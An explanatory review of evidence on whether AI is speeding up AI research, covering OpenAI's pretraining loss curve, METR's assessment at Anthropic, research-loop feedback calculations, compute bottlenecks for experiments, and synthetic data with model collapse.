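AI help can hardly explain why AI progress sped up in 2024, because Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. The more likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as is often possible in mathematics and programming, and the three measures that accelerated consist largely of those two subjects.

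### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

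Each figure is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the text that came next. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a year at the old pace raised that probability by about 2% for a typical piece of text, while a year at the new pace raises it by 17%.

Loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but a capability score of 149 rather than 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

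OpenAI measures loss before reinforcement learning begins, so more reinforcement learning can't directly explain why loss started falling faster.

The bend could still be partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small, and the way its models divide text into pieces has changed, which can shift the score. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

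On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a curve showing that the company's loss has also fallen over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says loss is useful in research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The levels of the two companies' curves aren't comparable, because the score depends on the test text and how each model divides it.

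### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

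The main public evidence that AI models are improving faster comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. One possible reason for the difference between this figure and Anthropic's is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

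The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no other change in pace. Recent internal models make that harder to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, finds that a jump combined with a 1.63-fold increase in pace also fits METR's data well. A jump raises capability only once, so if part of the 1.9 is a jump, extending the trend into next year would overstate future progress.

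METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old rate. But METR's main reasons for the guess are redacted, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions.

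Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation and did not see the redacted evidence.

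### Other explanations

Reinforcement learning explains the acceleration of 2024 well, but it explains Anthropic's recent pace less well. METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the rise of reasoning models. For reinforcement learning to explain the recent pace, it must have become much more productive after October 2025, which is possible but would itself need an explanation.

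Delayed work is a serious rival explanation for the bend in OpenAI's loss curve around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using chips that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around the time of the bend, known internally as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition.

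If that explanation is right, the sevenfold figure is misleading, because the stall lowered the earlier rate and the catching-up raised the recent one. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate. Loss should also fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a strengthening research loop would keep it falling quickly. The explanation does little to account for the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR found in a different measure.

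*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. More compute is the simplest explanation, since larger training runs produce better models, but compute was already growing quickly and would have had to grow even faster to speed up progress. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but the details are redacted.

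### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons backwards from the result:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If only algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
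2. Better algorithms require both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts the current figure at about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from their internal models. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because people tend to overestimate their own uplift and step 2 depends on an assumed weight. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift would have to be about 6 if researchers and compute are weighted equally, but less than 4 if researchers have a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3.

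Tom Davidson, one of the economists behind the network model of software, chips and output, divides the research loop into three stages. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, then asks what METR's findings imply about each:

- *Better models lead to more research labour.* This stage looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a modest rise in capability scores brought a large increase in effective labour.
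- *More labour leads to more research effort overall.* METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. They don't test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- *More research effort leads to better models.* This stage looks a little stronger, since some of the faster progress probably came from progress simply becoming easier.

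The first and third stages are alternative explanations for the same acceleration. Someone who doubts that AI has added much research labour has to conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected, unless hiring or the growth of experimental compute also sped up. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely, but adds that "it could still go either way".

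### Are benchmarks exaggerating the progress?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. A common extrapolation from ECI scores to METR's time horizon implies that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam compares this with company figures on how AI performs in their own work, and finds it 133 times too long for OpenAI and 177 times too long for Google. That puts the actual horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models instead of the best ones, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

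These figures are a good reason not to infer from benchmarks that AI can carry out a month-long research project alone. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI makes researchers much more productive. A researcher can give agents dozens of ten-minute jobs a day, or give one hint that lets an agent finish a long job. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard for real requests. If a quarter of them are impossible as stated, no model can reach 80%.

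Naam's argument has a more limited effect on METR's estimate, which compares Anthropic's scores with the company's earlier ones. Benchmarks that are too easy would therefore create a false appearance of acceleration only if the gap between benchmarks and real work had widened. OpenAI's figures suggest that it has, but Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing it.

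### The loop's strength in numbers

Even a real doubling caused entirely by AI would not show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI companies also keep adding researchers and chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far the loop is from that point. Their calculation follows a rise in algorithmic efficiency around the loop, using three quantities:

- The *capability elasticity* is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, meaning that efficiency is multiplied by 2.72. They use 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × 0.69 = 4.5 points.
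- The *gain per point* is how much one more ECI point raises research productivity.
- The *return to research* is 1, so efficiency grows as fast as research effort.

Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × capability elasticity × gain per point > 1

With their values, the gain per point has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate the actual gain from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and a rise of 16 ECI points since coding agents appeared. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 16 gives about 9% per point.

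With a return of 1, the loop has 56% of the strength it needs to keep progress from fading. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, research productivity currently rises by 48%, but it would have to double as well.

### Do the inputs measure the right things?

The uplift estimate matches the condition least well, because the condition concerns the productivity of research as a whole and Anthropic's staff estimated only their own output. If researchers and experimental compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, a fourfold uplift for researchers only doubles research productivity.

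An uplift of 2 is also plausible for the researchers themselves if they exaggerate. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in its *Notes*, infers from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that coding agents alone give its researchers an uplift of more than 2. With an uplift of 2, the gain per point is 4.3%, less than a third of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

The return to research is a closer match. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. But the definitions match only if "research effort" includes the same inputs. If an estimate counted only researchers while their compute was also growing, it would include progress that the added compute made possible, and the return would be too high for this calculation.

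Faster algorithmic progress raises one of the inputs and lowers another. Suppose the ECI rises by 16 points a year while training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together are equivalent to 12 times as much compute. Dividing 16 by the natural logarithm of 12 gives 6.4 points, close to the 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use.

If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same 16 points come from the equivalent of 40 times as much compute, and the capability elasticity falls to 4.3. The lower elasticity makes acceleration harder. But if the same research effort produced this faster progress, the return to research must be 2.1 instead of 1, which makes acceleration easier.

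| Assumptions | Gain per point needed | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| Return of 1, elasticity of 6.5 | 15% | 12 times |
| Return of 1.2 | 13% | 8 times |
| Return of 1.9 | 8% | 3.7 times |
| Tenfold algorithmic progress, return still 1 | 23% | 40 times |
| Tenfold algorithmic progress, return of 2.1 | 11% | 6 times |

With a fourfold uplift, the loop is strong enough to sustain itself only in the row with a return of 1.9. That is just above the break-even return of about 1.8, which is near the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. With a twofold uplift, the loop is too weak in every row.

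Tenfold progress is at the high end of what the evidence supports. The 700-fold reduction in the training time needed to match GPT-2 equals about 2.5-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 1.9-fold a year. Both annual figures leave out gains from reinforcement learning, so total progress could be much faster.

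### Could the loop have become strong enough since?

The 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If the uplift had reached 2 after the first 12 points and 4 after all 16, each of the last four points would have added 17%, enough to pass the baseline test. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

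The newer reports from Anthropic don't clearly show such a rise. If the uplift went from 4 in spring 2026 to 12 in the autumn, it tripled in about half a year. METR's trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year by dprkay's reading, or roughly 15 points in half a year, so the uplift grew by about 7% per point, slightly less than before. This comparison is very rough, since both uplifts are people's own estimates and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch AI's.

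A loop below the self-sustaining threshold can still speed up progress a lot while companies keep adding researchers and compute. At 0.56 of the threshold, an initial 1% gain leads to further gains of 0.56%, 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If outside inputs kept growing at steady rates, capability growth would eventually settle at 2.3 times its rate without AI's help. With an uplift of 2, it would settle at 1.4 times that rate. METR's estimate of 1.9 lies between these figures, so a loop below the threshold could have produced the whole acceleration.

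With full automation, any return above 1 would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the return stayed within Ho and Whitfill's range and nothing else held research back.

### When might AI research be automated?

Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Benjamin Todd, whose forecast Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. He considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

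Forecasts from models of the whole process tend to be later. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in METR's *Notes* that predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. The model predates the evidence from Anthropic, which surprised several forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. AI could lead a laboratory's research years before it could do the last 1% of the work, and those last tasks may slow the rest.

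## Can AI research advance without more computing power for experiments?

Even an AI system that could do every task in a research laboratory would have to find out which of its ideas work. No theory reliably predicts how a change to a language model's design or data will affect the finished model, so researchers have to use compute to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them.

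Even changes that work separately need to be tested together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied a set of improvements to an older version of the standard language-model design. Multiplying the separate gains gave an expected 3.5-fold reduction in training compute. The actual reduction was 1.3-fold, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

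Laboratories spend far more on this kind of exploration than on the training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of that. Most of the rest went to experiments, and some went to generating training data and to models that OpenAI never released.

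Stock market filings from two smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Anthropic spent a total of $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, including final runs, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

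These shares show that laboratories value experiments highly, but not what would happen if a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips. That depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

### Substitutes or complements?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between staff and experimental compute, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that a company tries to do its research as cheaply as possible. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company buys more compute per employee, and it buys a lot more if compute can easily replace staff.

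Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute raises compute per employee sixfold. On this estimate, staff and compute are strong substitutes.

But the companies' best models were also growing, and an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which research needs *frontier experiments*, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. A company that spends more on compute per employee may therefore be paying a higher price for experiments it can't do without. With this assumption, the same data give a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one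 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that staff and frontier experiments are perfect complements.

Chance can't explain such a large gap, so the answer depends on which assumption is right. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed σ. It changed σ greatly, which counts against the estimate of 2.58.

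A more basic problem with the −0.10 estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute in a company's training runs. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI implies that all research spending outside final runs was about nine times the spending on final runs. An error by a constant factor would not change σ, but a fixed ratio means that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The data therefore can't show companies choosing to run more or fewer of them, and the estimate comes only from how staff numbers moved with prices and the size of training runs.

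### Many researchers and no new chips

By the earlier test, progress in a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips accelerates if the return to research is above 1. Whitfill and Wu show that this test works only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. They find this fairly implausible.

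The table shows how much total research effort rises when only the number of researchers grows. It uses the constant-elasticity formula from the discussion of weak links and gives researchers and experimental compute equal weight.

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 100,000 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
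| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 316 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 35 times | 32,000 times | no ceiling |

A ceiling still allows a burst of progress. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.75, so the return to research is 1.33, and the laboratory suddenly has unlimited researchers. If σ is 0.83, algorithmic efficiency rises about 100-fold before its growth rate falls back to the old level. If σ is 0.5, it rises only 2.5-fold.

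### Can better research make up for fixed compute?

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop the research loop, using the σ of 0.7 in the table, which is an estimate for labour and capital in American factories. Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

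Davidson argues that factory estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. This is an equally good reason to distrust a ceiling of five and a forecast without a ceiling.

The history of AI doesn't show whether research can advance without more computing power, because compute per researcher has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues collected figures showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff at leading laboratories have recently grown two- to threefold a year. If AI automated research while the number of chips stayed fixed, compute per researcher would instead fall sharply.

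Davidson also expects experiments to need less computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can answer that only frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the laboratory uses these improvements to make its largest models more capable instead of training them with less computing power.

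Davidson responds that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence that small experiments are enough, because the number of researchers was growing and may have made up for the drop in frontier experiments. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

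Better choices could also get more out of each experiment. For example, researchers can stop a failing run early or design one run to answer two questions. On TasteVal, the best AI model's choices were worth as much as giving the best human expert 2.3 times as many chips. But Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A single 2.3-fold gain would replace about seven months of that growth, so the choice of experiments would have to keep improving to substitute for more compute.

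The factory estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. That would already exceed the maximum speedup of five times at a σ of 0.7. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the factory estimates, they are about AI research.

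Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would rise 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He expects a shortage of compute to matter little at first and much more later. In the table, the results for a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 differ by less than a factor of 2 with 100 times as many researchers, but by a factor of 16 with 100,000 times as many.

Anthropic's recent acceleration offers some evidence from inside a laboratory. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experimental compute is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses this formula:

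software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and compute makes it four times as fast. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

The formula has a σ of 1, so it puts no ceiling on research effort. Acceleration is still harder with a fixed supply of chips, because a 1% rise in labour adds only 0.55% to research effort. The return to research would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1. That is near the top of Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9.

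### Methods that work best in large models

Small experiments can also mislead researchers because some methods are *scale-dependent*, meaning they save a larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers about mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parts of a model for each piece of text. In the example, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as the ordinary one in a training run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A researcher with only enough computing power for the small run would see a saving of 9% and might drop the idea, even though it would cut the cost of the large run from $100 million to $25 million.

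Gundlach and colleagues found improvements in AI design and training that bring larger gains at larger scales. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. They extrapolate that it was 91 times as efficient at the scale Google researchers used when they introduced it in 2017. Another large gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. This made almost no difference at 10^20 operations but reduces the computing power needed for today's largest runs by a factor of ten or more.

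Such gains make algorithmic progress harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, given how much training runs grew, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with a doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the transformer.

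Both estimates cover only pretraining loss, so they leave out reinforcement learning. They may also understate how much scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought cites two later papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that increase with scale.

### How much does this weaken the research loop?

If the supply of chips is fixed, new methods can't become more valuable through larger training runs. Estimates of the return to research from a period of growing compute are therefore too high for this case. If algorithmic progress were half as fast as it appeared, an estimated return of 1.9 would fall to 0.95. That is below the 1 needed for acceleration, so progress would not accelerate even if research were fully automated.

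Davidson argues that the correction is much smaller, because AI companies probably compare their newest algorithms with those of a few months or a year earlier, and not with those of 2017. Davidson's invented example has these steps:

1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026, it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25.
2. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model. The company concludes that its algorithms have become 3.3 times as efficient.
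3. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match this smaller model, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

In growth-rate terms, a 2.5-fold gain is about three-quarters of a 3.3-fold gain, so the correction would lower a return of 1.9 to about 1.4 and a return of 1.2 to about 0.9. Even this "small" effect could determine whether the loop sustains itself if the return is near the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range.

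Davidson is right that the 155-fold figure is a poor guide to today's laboratories. A run of 10^18 operations is ten million times smaller than one of 10^25, and an automated laboratory would start with the chips of a leading company. But this argument is about how much known methods gain from scale, so it leaves open whether researchers could find an advance as important as the transformer with experiments that fit on a fixed number of chips.

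Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute. But they also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do.

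Forethought adds that larger runs may make new kinds of improvement possible. An automated laboratory that started after another large expansion of compute might find many ideas that would be useless today. Past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to future rates, which could be higher or lower.

### The experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would be for a leading laboratory to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of additional people. An even cheaper option would be to ask the laboratory's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

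The survey could not settle much because managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ. With the equal weights used in the table, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 47% if it is 2.58. A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 2, 10 and 35 for the same values of σ, and those differences are large enough to detect even in a noisy experiment. A laboratory can't increase the number of people on a team a hundredfold, but it may be able to do so with AI agents. The version with agents is therefore better suited to the question, and it is also cheaper.

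Some teams would get the usual number of agents and others a hundred times as many, and each team would have either a small or a large compute budget for experiments. The laboratory would then have to test the teams' best methods in a large training run, because a small one could miss gains that depend on scale. It would also have to count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run their experiments, since adding agents would otherwise raise the compute count too.

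Companies could publish simpler figures in the meantime. Davidson asks them to report how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's training compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies divide their compute. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that share rose while total compute stayed flat and algorithms kept improving as fast as before, it would suggest that AI labour can replace some experiments, though only random assignment could rule out other causes.

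## Can data made by AI train better AI?

Compute for experiments helps a laboratory find better ways to train models on text, but the laboratory also needs the text. People wrote nearly all the text used to train early language models, and they don't write much faster than they used to.

### A finite stock of human text

Developers measure text in *tokens*, the pieces a model splits it into, which average about 0.8 of an English word each. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Chan and colleagues still relied on this work in September 2026.

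The figure depends on which text developers can use and how many times they can reuse it. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that models can learn as well from carefully filtered web pages as from books and scientific papers, and that they can train on the same text several times with little loss. Together these findings raised the estimated stock at least tenfold.

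The standard recipe for getting the best model from a given amount of compute uses about 20 tokens of text for each adjustable number in the model. Under this recipe, quadrupling compute means doubling both the size of the model and the amount of text. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the need for text roughly doubles every year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. After a little over four doublings, in about 2028, training would require 300 trillion tokens, the estimated stock. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 2026 to 2032. A tenfold error in the estimated stock would move the date by only about three years.

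Companies also have a reason to use more text for a given model size than the recipe suggests. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, which matters when it serves millions of customers. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust the stock of text by 2025 if they used 100 times the recipe's ratio of text to model size. Patel and Han write that the leading models use up to 100 times the recipe's ratio, so some companies may already be close to exhausting the stock.

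Progress would not stop as soon as developers ran out of new text. They could keep enlarging their models without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues think could bring gains equal to those from up to 100 times as much compute before levelling off. At recent rates, compute takes about three years to grow that much.

New web pages won't fill the gap with human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that in August 2026, 24% of the pages an automated program could reach contained text AI wrote or edited. The share is rising by 8.1 percentage points a year.

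### How copies of copies lose the rare cases

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a known danger of training on AI-written text, which it calls *model collapse*. The paper's simplest case does not involve a neural network.

An archive might hold 1,000 sentences, one of which mentions a rare disease. A model learns the frequency of every sentence exactly, then writes 1,000 sentences of its own. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the disease, so the chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model, trained only on those sentences, gives the disease a probability of zero, and no later model trained the same way can bring it back.

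| Share of the original archive | Gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

If this goes on long enough, the archive will contain only copies of a single sentence. Real models lose rare cases for other reasons too. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that the settings people use to get reliable answers favour likely words, which removes unusual text sooner than random sampling would.

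Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model with 125 million adjustable numbers. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that perplexity on real articles rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

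### Keeping the original text

Old training data usually remains available when developers train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing old data with synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated, with adding synthetic data to the old data. The researchers trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, errors rose round after round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. Having more data was not the whole explanation, because errors still rose when the researchers replaced the old stories with a set of new ones as large as the combined set.

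GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the experiment shows that a fixed reference stops the drift even if people didn't write it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that error stays bounded if AI-made data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. Each round of generating data and retraining adds some random error. If the new data replace the old, the total squared error after n rounds is n times that of a single round. If all the data are kept, the newest batch is only 1/n of the collection in round n, so its error moves the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total squared error stays below 1.65 times that of a single round.

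| Rounds | New data replace old | Old data replaced by ever larger new sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

(The numbers are multiples of the squared error after one round.)

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these results make the popular fear that future models will be useless unrealistic. AI companies already hold copies of the web from before it filled with AI text. In the archive example, one sentence takes longer to take over when the archive is larger and more varied, and in a collection as large as the web it would take trillions of models. But the first row of the table shows that a fact that appears once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, whether the archive holds a thousand sentences or a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that losing rare cases is a real threat. Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues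 kept all the data in a test with pictures of faces, the later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

It is also not enough for errors to stop growing, because a data loop drives progress only if each addition makes the next model better. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict the bound of 1.65, because an error can stay bounded without falling. The definition of collapse in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) is stricter for the same reason. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than the same amount of natural data would have given.

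### Rewriting what people wrote

The largest public test of synthetic text in pretraining gave mixed results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. To make the synthetic text, they had an existing model rewrite web pages in clearer prose, rewrite them as questions and answers, or write new "textbooks" from an outline.

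When the training set was large, models trained on one-third AI-rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and AI-written textbooks alone were clearly worse. Using a larger model to write the text did not reliably help, which suggests that better models will not automatically write better training text.

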